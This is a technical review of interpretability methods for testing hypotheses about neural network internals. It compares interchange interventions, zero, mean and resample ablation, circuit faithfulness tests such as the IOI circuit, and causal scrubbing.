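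These swaps locate the calculation, but the result is "February" whether the model calculated 14 or stored only the month. To separate the two accounts, the researchers copied the result subspace from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, which should then give 14 only if the model had calculated that sum. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting an odd echo in which it answered 114. Copying from questions whose sums were 9 and 21 led to different numbers, even though both sums correspond to September. Swaps in the other direction, such as copying from "6+8=" to make the model answer "February", succeeded at least 40% of the time across months, weekdays and hours.

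The cross-task swaps are stronger evidence than a high IIA within one task, because the training never rewarded a subspace for working across tasks. The swaps also helped explain the model's errors. On questions the model got wrong, the swap still recovered the right sum (30 for "twenty months after October") in 63% of cases. The model therefore often failed after the addition, when it converted the sum into a month.

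Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, whose outputs pointed into the result subspace for addition. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%.

### Learning a subspace without writing the algorithm

DAS requires an algorithm that can supply the right answer for every swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that the loss uses only this answer, not the steps that led to it. In their method, the researcher specifies a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them.

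For the position variable in the multiple-choice task, the researcher lists each question's option labels in order and specifies that the base should take on the source's position. The training target is the model's own probability for each position on the source question. The swap is the same as in DAS. The replacement value still has a declared meaning because the researcher specifies how changing the variable changes the answer, but the researcher need not explain how the model computes the position.

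With the same data and amount of training, the method performed about as well as DAS on the MIB benchmark. It did no better on the carry variable in Llama-3.1, with an average IIA of 52% compared with 54% for DAS, and it did worse on facts about cities. For some variables it also saves little work, because listing the two possible sums with and without a carry requires solving the addition.

Muratore and Mathis used the multiple-choice task to measure how much it helps to match bases and sources carefully. Shuffling which source went with which base lowered IIA by 0.07 points when the targets came from the model, and by 1.34 points when they came from the algorithm. Drawing the sources from a smaller set of prompts lowered it by a further 5.63 points. These results are compatible with the RAVEL result because the two experiments changed different things. The shuffled multiple-choice pairs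 still varied both the position and the labels, whereas ordinary DAS in RAVEL had no pairs in which the answer should stay the same. The kinds of difference that the pairs cover seem to matter more than how exactly each base is matched with its source.

Taking the targets from the model also changes which value a source activation is taken to represent when the model makes a mistake. An algorithm assigns the source the correct value, but the network may have computed a different one. Researchers usually avoid this problem by discarding questions the model gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis kept them in an experiment on school science questions, where Gemma-2 2B answered about 80% of the training questions correctly. They then tested 111 pairs in which the model answered the source question incorrectly. Swaps in a subspace trained on the model's own probabilities transferred that wrong answer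 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers.

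## What zero and mean ablation assert, and how far results depend on the choice

An activation copied from a source input, in whole or in part, represents a value of a variable in the hypothesised algorithm. Many ablation studies instead use zeros or averages, which usually do not represent such a value. Geiger and colleagues fit these studies into the theory by pairing the network with a much simpler high-level model, which has a switch in place of the algorithm's variable.

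### Ablation as a switch

The simpler model has an input $X$, an output $Y$ and a binary variable $Z$, which is 0 when a component runs normally and 1 when the experimenter has ablated it. $X$ and $Z$ both influence $Y$, and neither influences the other.

Geiger and colleagues work this out for concept erasure, where researchers try to remove information about a concept from a hidden vector. They might set the vector to zero or to an average, or project it onto a subspace that should no longer contain the concept. The researcher has to state what the network should do without the concept. This is a function $A_C$, which has a value only for inputs where the concept matters. If the concept is "dog", $A_C$ gives inaccurate captions for pictures of dogs and has no value for other pictures. The mechanism for the output is

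$$F_Y(x,z) = \begin{cases} A_C(x) & \text{if } z = 1 \text{ and } A_C(x) \text{ has a value} \\ \mathcal{L}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the network's ordinary output. The map $\tau$ sets $Z$ to 0 if the component has the value that the input would normally give it, and to 1 otherwise. Apart from plain inputs, $\omega$ covers only the ablation, which it translates as $Z = 1$. The abstraction holds if the ablated network gives the degraded answers wherever $A_C$ has a value and its usual answers everywhere else.

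Any baseline will do, because the replacement value only has to mean "ablated". But the high-level causal model then has no variable for the concept or the values it might take. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies can test whether a network uses a concept, but "do not characterize how that concept is used". For example, if a subspace carries the kind of animal in a picture, copying its value from a picture of a cat should make the network describe a cat, while erasing it should only make the caption wrong.

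The hierarchical equality network shows that a switch model commits a researcher to very little. With zeros in the first cell, the network answers True exactly when the second pair matches, and with the mean in that cell, it answers True exactly when the second pair doesn't match. In the shifted version, zeros make it always answer False. Using each pattern as the function $A_C$ gives a switch model that predicts every answer of the corresponding ablated network. All three models imply that the network uses the cell, but their predictions for the network without it differ, and none of them represents the cell as comparing two shapes.

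The first of the three also has a formal problem, because the definition, taken literally, requires every ablation to change the component's value. When the first pair already matches, writing zeros changes nothing, so $\tau$ sets $Z$ to 0 while the high-level model has $Z = 1$.

A switch model is informative only if the researcher chooses $A_C$ before running the experiment, because an $A_C$ defined afterward to match the ablated network's behavior can fit almost any result. Predicting only that performance will fall constrains $A_C$ weakly, since many functions satisfy that prediction.

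### Cutting away everything outside a circuit

Geiger and colleagues treat the standard faithfulness test in the same way. Here $Z$ records whether the experimenter has severed every connection outside the circuit, so that the receiving components get fixed values $g$ in place of the real signals. The researcher specifies the behaviour $B$ that the circuit should preserve, and the output mechanism becomes

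$$F_Y(x,z) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}(x) & \text{if } z = 0 \\ B(x) & \text{if } z = 1 \text{ and } B(x) \text{ has a value} \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\bot$ marks inputs that the behaviour does not cover.

This gives the faithfulness test a high-level counterpart, which it lacked when the high-level model was an algorithm whose variables did not include the components outside the circuit. The values $g$ are part of the intervention that $\omega$ translates, so changing them from zeros to averages changes the claim being tested, and a circuit can satisfy one claim but violate the other.

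The model does not include the roles of the components inside the circuit. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit would have recovered 87% of the logit difference however they had described its 26 heads. Their evidence for the heads' roles came from other experiments, such as the swaps that separated a name from its position.

### Steering and integrated gradients

Activation steering also uses the freedom to define $\omega$ on interventions other than swaps, and it has a similar drawback. According to Geiger and colleagues, a successful interchange analysis implies some ability to control the network, but the reverse does not hold.

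Integrated gradients, the method for dividing credit among inputs or neurons, requires a baseline too. Let $y$ be a hidden vector on the base input, $y'$ the baseline, and $f(y)$ the network's output when the hidden vector is $y$. The score of neuron $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(y, y') = (y_i - y'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\delta y + (1-\delta)y'\big)}{\partial y_i}\, d\delta$$

and the scores add up to $f(y) - f(y')$. Researchers typically set $y'$ to zero. Geiger and colleagues point out that if $y'$ is the activation from a source input, subtracting the scores from the ordinary output gives exactly the output after an interchange intervention. Nobody would calculate it that way, since a direct swap is far cheaper, but it gives the scores a clear interpretation. They divide the effect of a swap among the neurons.

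The baseline affects how the method divides credit between neurons. Suppose the output is the product of two neurons, both equal to 1 on the base input. With a baseline of zero for both, each neuron gets a score of 1/2. If the baseline comes from a source input on which the first neuron is 0 and the second is still 1, the first neuron gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. The total effect is 1 in both cases.

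Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a common method of searching for circuits, is related to the second option. It estimates the effect of swapping each component by averaging gradients at several points between an altered prompt and the original.

### The indirect object circuit under other ablations

Under the theory, a circuit's score can depend on the baseline, but how much it does is an empirical question. Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit using several variations of the original procedure.

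One variation is whether to overwrite nodes or edges. Wang and colleagues specified the connections between heads in their circuit but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating a node sends the replacement value to every later component. Ablating edges is more precise because a head can send its real output along one connection and a replacement along another.

| Change to the procedure | Share of the logit difference recovered |
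|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from one three-name prompt instead of a mean | Lower on average, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position, not only the specified ones | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Steadily higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts instead of dividing the two averages | Substantially higher |

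With edge ablation at specific token positions, the median was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues consider this worrying because this version of the test is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does, so it is not a better result than 87%. Something outside the circuit must normally weaken that preference.

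The results for single prompts and for the number of prompts are probably connected, because averaging over one prompt is the same as resampling, and adding prompts gradually moves the replacement towards the true mean. If resampling scores lower than the mean does, we would expect the score to rise with the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over only about seven prompts per template, so a larger set would probably have raised their 87%.

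The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 98%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found real prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference. The middle half of the prompts alone spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

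### Whether a clear question settles the ablation

Early guidance treated these choices mostly as a matter of good technique. Zhang and Nanda recommended using activations from altered prompts rather than Gaussian noise, because noise can push a network into states unlike its usual ones. They also generally preferred measuring effects by logit difference rather than probability. Heimersheim and Nanda advised using noising to test whether a component is necessary and denoising to test whether it is sufficient.

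To denoise a whole circuit, a researcher runs the altered prompt and restores only the circuit's components. Miller and colleagues caution that the original signal can still spread through connections outside the circuit. Overwriting everything outside the circuit prevents this.

To support their view that the ablation helps define the task, they use a network whose algorithm is known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such program computes, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, one attention head uses its connection to the input only to get the position of each token. The third token is in third place whatever the string contains, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection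 has to be included.

An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this network. The algorithms used resampling or approximations to it, but the study judged them against the circuit needed under zero ablation, so all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit needed under resampling as the reference and had all three algorithms score edges, each recovered it perfectly.

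This suggests that a clear enough question determines which ablation is correct. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to rebuild the behaviour from scratch, including its constant parts, while mean or resample ablation suits one who wants to know how the output depends on the input. The causal abstraction account supports the second choice for claims about variables, because an interchange intervention cannot change a quantity that has only one value.

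Even a clear question may not settle whether to use a mean or individual draws. One view is that researchers want the average output over all possible replacements, $\mathbb{E}[f(x, A(X'))]$, and that mean ablation, $f(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$, is an approximation that takes less compute. Estimating the average output does require many draws for each input. A single draw takes no more compute than the mean, but it can push the output towards one particular altered answer, which the mean avoids. How well mean ablation approximates the average output depends on what the rest of the network does with the mean activation.

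In the hierarchical equality network, mean ablation closely approximates the average output under resampling but not the individual outputs. When the second pair does not match, the network's output is −2.00 under mean ablation and averages −1.91 over all resampled first pairs. But each individual resample gives an output that is either almost exactly zero or below −2.6. These two groups lead to opposite answers, which is why resampling and mean ablation gave different accuracies.

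### When different baselines should agree

We can make this more precise by splitting a component's activation into a constant part and a varying part, $A(x) = \mu + v(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average over the reference distribution. Mean ablation removes $v(x)$, resampling replaces it with $v(X')$, and zero ablation removes $\mu$ as well. If $m(a)$ is the performance measure when the activation is $a$, a second-order expansion around the mean gives

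$$\mathbb{E}\big[m(\mu + v(X'))\big] \approx m(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ at $\mu$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activation. Mean ablation and the average over resamples should agree if the measure is nearly linear over the range of the activation, or if the activation varies little. Zero ablation should agree with them if the later layers do not depend on $\mu$. The three can also agree, less interestingly, because each does so much damage that performance falls to its minimum.

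In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied a task where we can work out which baselines should agree. A language model sees sums that are all off by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and then has to complete "3+3=". Gemma-2 9B learns from the examples to answer 7. Ye and colleagues identified six attention heads that seem to carry the extra "add one" step over to the final question.

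To test this, they replaced the outputs of these heads with their outputs on a prompt containing ordinary sums. With 16 examples in the prompt, accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The replacement activation here means roughly "add nothing", so the hypothesis predicts a specific answer, 6, and not just a failure to give 7.

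Zeros should have the same effect if these heads write almost nothing important when there is no extra step. An average over prompts with ordinary sums should work if the heads' outputs are similar on all of them. But an average over off-by-one prompts could preserve the step the ablation is meant to remove, because every prompt in the set requires it. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in the IOI task by averaging over prompts without a repeated name.

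The heads' outputs also depend on the digits in the question. When Ye and colleagues added each head's output separately to an unrelated prompt, one head promoted the next number up, while another suppressed the original number. Averaging over questions with different digits would mix the contributions for different numbers, so a mean over off-by-one prompts might preserve only part of the step.

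#### Zeros and means on the circuits of six tasks

Li and Subramani provide the broadest recent comparison of zero and mean ablation. They looked for circuits in five language models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. They asked whether the same units recur across examples of a task, and whether ablating a task's circuit harms that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. The table shows average results for the circuits they found with EAP-IG. Necessity is the accuracy lost from ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost from ablating a random set of the same size and type, as a fraction of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is the loss from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

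| Units in the circuit | Measure | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | Necessity | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and MLPs | Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Single neurons | Necessity | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Single neurons | Specificity gap | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

Zero and mean ablation both lead to the conclusion that circuits made of heads and MLPs are important but hardly specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons are much more specific. For heads and MLPs, the accuracy losses under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, task and ablated circuit.

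Some of this agreement is unsurprising. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the units in the first kind of circuit were whole MLPs, and removing several of those is likely to cause serious damage with any baseline. Results can also correlate highly across many circuits and still differ widely for a single one. With a different search method, the neuron circuits of one Llama model had a necessity of 0.49 under zero ablation and 0.36 under mean ablation.

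The search method mattered more than the baseline. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

#### A small effect under three baselines

The choice of baseline matters more when the effect is small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether a model uses different mechanisms to copy common and rare words. The researchers extracted circuits from five Pythia models, using separate sets of prompts for four frequency bands and a mixed control set. The extraction algorithm removes a connection if resampling it barely changes the output. The circuits for different bands had different connections, which could mean that each band has its own mechanism.

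To find out, the researchers took the connections shared by all five circuits and added those that appeared for only one set of prompts. If these extra connections were specialised, they should help mainly on the prompts they came from. The table gives the gain in accuracy on those prompts, followed by the average gain on the others.

| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 and 0.282 | 0.127 and 0.127 | 0.401 and 0.386 |
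| Pythia-410M | 0.450 and 0.434 | 0.001 and 0.002 | 0.361 and 0.293 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 and 0.485 | 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.427 and 0.358 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 and 0.733 | 0.004 and 0.003 | 0.141 and 0.093 |

With resampling, the extra connections helped almost as much on the other prompts, which is good evidence against specialisation. They still had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own prompts. The paper attributes this to the resampling procedure, because the advantage disappeared with zero ablation and was not significant with mean ablation.

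The table gives only weak support for that explanation. Under zero ablation, the three largest models could barely do the task, so there was almost no gain to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 0.05 to 0.07, larger than the 0.02 to 0.03 under resampling, and it missed significance only because the results were noisier. Most of the connections' effect is clearly common to all kinds of prompts, but the results from the three baselines leave it unclear whether a small specialised effect also exists.

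In the same study, the choice between nodes and edges had a much larger effect. Some evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. Compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. In the IOI experiments, edge ablation gave higher scores than node ablation, so neither kind of test is always more lenient.

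### Where the ablation acts and how large it is

Some differences between ablation results have nothing to do with the choice between zero, mean and resample. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined code that was supposed to set single heads in GPT-2 small to zero. An attention layer first computes a vector $z_h$ for each head $h$, then combines them into one output,

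$$a = \sum_h W_h z_h$$

where $W_h$ is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to head $h$. Setting $z_h$ to zero removes the head. The code instead set a block of coordinates of $a$ to zero, which removes part of every head's contribution and usually all of none.

On a simple copying task, the effects of the two interventions across all 144 heads correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same error would spoil an interchange intervention, even with a well-chosen source input, because the overwritten coordinates do not correspond to any one head.

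After correcting the code, Huang compared the five heads with the largest effects to random sets of five. On held-out examples, ablating one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, since GPT-2 was right 99.5% of the time before any ablation. On an arithmetic control task, it got none of the problems right, so accuracy could not fall.

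The evidence that these heads matter specifically for copying was weaker. Ablating them affected copying more than arithmetic, and this gap was larger than for random heads, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.078), and a larger run gave even weaker evidence (p = 0.274). Huang used only zero ablation, so part of the effect may come from putting the network into an unusual state.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, addressed a similar worry about mean ablation. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar{x}$ adds a disturbance $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. Accuracy may fall because the network has lost what the block computed, or because any disturbance of that size at that point would do harm. As a control, they added the same disturbance at the same place with its coordinates shuffled, which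 preserves its length but means it no longer lines up with what the block computed.

In tests on 50,000 pictures, the real and shuffled disturbances did almost equal damage to MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers. For the smallest MambaVision model, the 90% interval for the average difference ran from −0.044 to 0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, the real disturbance to a single block did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one, so the method can detect a difference when there is one.

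MambaVision's blocks also had less room to show a difference, because removing one lowered accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 points on average, compared with about 2 points in the attention-only models. The share of the damage that depended on a block's content was similar in MambaVision and in Swin-T, the other attention-only model, at least when measured by accuracy.

Removing all of MambaVision's Mamba blocks, or all of its attention blocks, did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Shuffled disturbances of the same size compounded much less. The blocks therefore carry information that matters, but the network can do without any one of them. Backup heads create the same difficulty in the IOI circuit, and changing the baseline for a single block would not solve it.

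## Causal scrubbing and resampling within one high-level value

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by making many swaps at once between inputs that have the same value of a variable. If the hypothesis is correct, these swaps should leave the output unchanged. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the method in a draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, and Redwood Research published its version in 2022 as *Causal Scrubbing*.

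The method makes two kinds of replacement:

- If a component carries a variable under the hypothesis, it gets its activation from a random input with the same value of that variable.
- If a component has no role under the hypothesis, it gets its activation from any random input.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

### The procedure on four components

Chan and colleagues explain the procedure with a small network that reads three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Components A, B and C each read all three, and D combines their outputs to predict a label, True or False. The hypothesis is that A computes whether $z_1 > 3$, B computes whether $z_2 > 3$, C does nothing relevant, and D computes whether at least one of the two inequalities is true.

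Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), with the label True. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Draw an input for D that agrees with the reference on D's variable, which is true. One such input is (8, 0, 4).
2. Draw an input for A that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether $z_1 > 3$, such as (4, 9, 1). Under the hypothesis, A needs only the first number, so take the other two from a random input, such as (2, 1, 8). A then reads (4, 1, 8).
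3. Do the same for B. The second number in (8, 0, 4) is not above 3, so draw an input like (7, 2, 5), keep the 2, and take the other numbers from a random input, such as (6, 5, 3). B reads (6, 2, 3).
4. Run C on any random input, such as (1, 3, 9).
5. Run D on the three resulting activations and compare its prediction with the reference label.

If the hypothesis is right, A's activation represents true, B's represents false, and D still predicts True, even though the numbers in this run came from five different inputs.

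B's variable was true on the reference input, where $z_2$ was 6, but it is false in the scrubbed run. The procedure allows this because D's variable has the same value either way. Each draw only has to match the input drawn one step closer to the output, so intermediate values can change as long as the final answer stays the same.

An ordinary run can't produce this combination because it has only one $z_2$, while A has to receive a random $z_2$ and B has to receive one with a particular property. Chan and colleagues therefore picture the network unfolded into a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. Replacing an activation then means replacing the inputs above it in the tree. The algorithm follows one path at a time, so it never has to build the whole tree.

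Unfolding also allows mixtures that ordinary swaps cannot produce. Suppose B feeds D both directly and through C. If a researcher overwrites B and C in the ordinary network, using one source input for each, D receives information from two inputs. In the tree, the copy of B that feeds D, the copy of B that feeds C, and the numbers fed to C can come from three different inputs. But the number of copies can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesised algorithm.

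With these draws, each variable in the algorithm receives the same joint distribution of inputs as in ordinary runs. Of all the ways to fill in the tree that satisfy this condition, scrubbing uses the one with maximum entropy, meaning that everything the hypothesis leaves open is as random as possible.

### What the scores measure

Scrubbing gives one score for the whole hypothesis. Redwood Research scales the average loss so that the intact model scores 100% and a model whose outputs are paired with random labels scores 0%:

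$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The first test used a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The basic hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Adding details about how the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88%, and adding details about the third instead gave 84%. With both sets of details, the score fell to 72%, and a single run could combine 51 different inputs.

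The second test concerned induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B … A". A simple account of these heads in a two-layer model recovered 35% of the loss. Redwood Research raised this to 86%, mostly by revising the account so that the heads could use information from more pathways.

These scores depend on how much of the network the hypothesis allows the experimenter to replace. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements and is easier to refute, while adding pathways to it allows fewer. The rise from 35% to 86% shows that the extra pathways carried relevant information, but part of any such rise comes from replacing less of the network. In a comment a few months after publication, one of the team admitted they were confused about what the numbers meant.

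Buck Shlegeris, another of the method's inventors, later thought that few people had built on it, partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Kousar and Zia nevertheless credit it with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate circuits.

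### Where scrubbing and interchange tests disagree

An interchange test also uses sources with a different value of the variable, and it compares the network's new output with the algorithm's. Scrubbing does not need the algorithm's output, because it tests only whether performance is preserved.

The table compares the two on the handmade hierarchical equality network, which outputs True if both pairs of shapes match or neither does. We assume that all 81 inputs are equally common. The last column gives the IIA for swaps of the first cell.

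| Hypothesis | Accuracy after scrubbing | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| The first cell carries $Y_1$ and the second carries $Y_2$ | 100% | 100% |
| Both cells carry the whole input, and the output is the right answer for the input in the first | 100% | 56% |
| The first cell carries $Y_1$, and the output compares it with the second pair directly | 56% | 100% |
| As in the first row, but with True and False exchanged for $Y_1$ | 100% | 0% |

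The second hypothesis is a version of the claim that everything matters. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, point out that scrubbing always accepts this claim. If a cell carries the whole input, only the same input has the same value, so both cells always get their activations from one input and the network answers correctly. An interchange test rejects the hypothesis. When the first cell is swapped, the algorithm gives the source's answer, but the network combines the source's first pair with the base's second. The two answers agree only if the source's and base's second pairs are both matching or both non-matching, which happens in 5/9 of cases.

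The third hypothesis is true but incomplete. It leaves out the second cell, which the network needs to compare the second pair. (Scrubbing requires every connection in the algorithm to exist in the network, so we have to add a direct input-to-output connection with a weight of zero.) Interchange swaps of the first cell leave the second running normally, so every prediction is right. But scrubbing fills the second cell with a random activation, and accuracy falls to 5/9.

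Jenner and colleagues describe a stricter interchange test that also swaps components outside the alignment. This test would reject the third hypothesis too. Causal scrubbing could still be stricter than this test in other cases, because its tree allows extra mixtures.

Causal scrubbing compares average performance rather than individual outputs, so errors can cancel out, and a false hypothesis can improve the score. For example, suppose a model must either guess a bit it cannot work out or decline to answer. On easy questions, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard questions, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses on easy questions and declines hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points if both kinds are equally common.

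Now suppose someone claims that the model's output represents its guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. For a hard question whose answer is 1, scrubbing then draws half its sources from easy questions on which the model guessed 1. Copying that guess earns 10 points. The average for hard questions rises from 0 to 5, the average for easy ones falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the overall average rises to about 2.6. The overall increase comes from the rule for choosing sources, which uses correct answers that the model does not compute.

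Sampling irrelevant components separately can also improve the score by removing harmful correlations. Suppose two irrelevant heads add identical noise $e$ to the output. Their total noise, $2e$, has variance $4\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $e$. If each head gets its activation from a different random input, the variance is only $2\sigma^2$. By default, scrubbing prevents this error by using the same random input for all the irrelevant components that feed directly into a given component. As a more general safeguard, Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis and distrusting it if those details change the score substantially.

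#### Checking one step at a time

Jenner and colleagues compare both methods with a third, locally consistent abstraction, which Jenner had proposed. It requires an explicit map $\tau$ from activations to values of the algorithm's variables, and it checks each variable $X$ separately:

$$f_X \circ \tau = \tau \circ f_{\Pi_X}$$

Here $f_{\Pi_X}$ is the network's computation of the component that carries $X$, and $f_X$ is the corresponding step in the algorithm. Translating the incoming activations with $\tau$ and then applying $f_X$ should give the same value as applying $f_{\Pi_X}$ and then translating its output. Researchers can learn $\tau$ from data, but it must leave the final output unchanged.

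The check stops after one step, so the altered activation never reaches the rest of the network. Each incoming activation can be one that the network produces, although activations from different inputs may form an unfamiliar combination. In the other two methods, such a combination can produce a new activation that passes to later layers.

A local check can miss whole mechanisms. If a network contains two copies of a circuit and averages their outputs, an account of only one copy can pass because every step in it is right. Scrubbing and interchange tests would usually expose the other copy, but an account with invented steps can pass them if those steps do not affect the final output. For example, if the output is the same for every input, any intermediate algorithm passes.

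The methods also treat small errors differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum with high numerical precision, and the proposed algorithm does the same calculation with lower precision. Each step of the algorithm nearly matches the network's, but their results soon diverge because the system is chaotic. A local check finds only small errors, while a test of the final output finds a complete failure. The local result seems more informative for a researcher who wants to know whether the network follows a certain procedure, but it doesn't reliably predict the output of a long simulation.

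### Whether scrubbing tests the algorithm

Geiger and colleagues argue that scrubbing uses the high-level model only to choose source inputs and never intervenes on it, so scrubbing does not show that interventions on the two models match. They therefore represent scrubbing with the same binary switch as other ablations. On this reading, the score measures how well the network preserves a behaviour under a certain family of ablations.

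Nitishinskaya, one of the inventors of scrubbing, had earlier defended it in a reply to Jenner and colleagues. Nitishinskaya considers an important part of the method to be its account of which interventions a researcher should make to judge a hypothesis. The restriction to replacements that preserve the algorithm's values is not essential in this view, and remained only because nobody had yet written up an extension. Nitishinskaya sees unfolding mainly as a way to express more detailed hypotheses, for instance that one head matters only through its effect on one later head.

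When a reader suggested adding replacements that should change the output, the team replied that these might push the network so far off distribution that a correct hypothesis would fail. Using a source with the same high-level value doesn't remove this risk, because scrubbing combines activations from many inputs.

The last row of the equality table supports Geiger and colleagues. Swapping True and False for $Y_1$ produces an algorithm that gives the wrong answer to every input. Scrubbing still draws the same sources and gives a perfect score, because it uses only how a variable groups inputs, not the value assigned to each group or what the algorithm does with that value.

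But scrubbing is distinctive because the hypothesis determines which replacements should be harmless, and the experiment can show that they are not. The switch model leaves this out. For a component that carries a variable, a replacement within one value also naturally corresponds to setting the high-level variable to the value it already has. Scrubbing can therefore refute a claim about which differences between inputs a component ignores, but supporting a claim about what the network does when the variable changes requires changing the variable.

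### Resampling or averaging the components left out

Scrubbing also uses randomly drawn activations as the baseline for components that the hypothesis calls irrelevant. Chan and colleagues use "irrelevant" to mean that the component carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work with any value in it. Huge values would break almost any network, and later layers may still rely on the component's usual range of activations. A random draw preserves that range but breaks the link between the activation and the current input.

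They have three objections to zeros and means:

- These values can put the network in a state unlike its usual ones.
- Their effect on performance is unpredictable. For example, a network that predicts a quantity might give higher answers when a component is at its mean. Mean ablation would then improve its performance on data where it usually guesses too low and harm it where it usually guesses too high.
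- They remove variation that the network may depend on. Suppose a network normally uses components M1 and M2, but has learned to use M3 if M2 is silent. If M2's mean is zero, mean ablation activates the backup and makes M2 look irrelevant. Resampling M2 supplies misleading information instead, and performance falls.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* based its method on causal scrubbing but used mean ablation. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code with most weights held at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when every other node was fixed at its mean over the training data. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had just 12 nodes and 9 connections.

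The circuits did not fully meet either of scrubbing's requirements. To test whether activations with the same supposed meaning were interchangeable, the researchers restricted each node to two values. This preserved performance on some tasks but not others. A failure here does not always mean the interpretation is wrong, because some understandable nodes need more than two values, such as one that distinguishes being outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

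Even by itself, the second requirement, free resampling of irrelevant nodes, was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues call mean ablation a strictly weaker test. That fairly describes their results, but it isn't logically necessary, because a later layer might work well with every real activation but poorly with a mean that no input produces.

They give several reasons for accepting the weaker test. An unusual state matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and in that case it should hurt performance much more often than help it. Unpredictable effects should also make the circuits look worse on average. To address the loss of variation, they ablated the circuits themselves and performance collapsed, which they acknowledge reduces the concern but does not eliminate it.

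The first two replies are reasonable for an average over 20 tasks, but they give less assurance about any single circuit. The third is weaker, because its check can succeed with the wrong circuit. In the example with a backup, mean ablation could select M1 and M3 as the circuit, even though the intact network uses M1 and M2. Ablating M1 and M3 would still destroy performance, because the network needs M1. Resampling M2 would expose the mistake.

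Gao and colleagues also rejected activation patching between paired prompts, although it made good scores much easier to get. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string to continue the code correctly. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name intact and misses the part of the circuit that copies it to the final position. Mean ablation over the training data removes the name, so the circuit has to include that step. Resampling from the training data would usually remove the name too, so this is a reason to use a broad reference distribution, but not a reason to prefer the mean to resampling.

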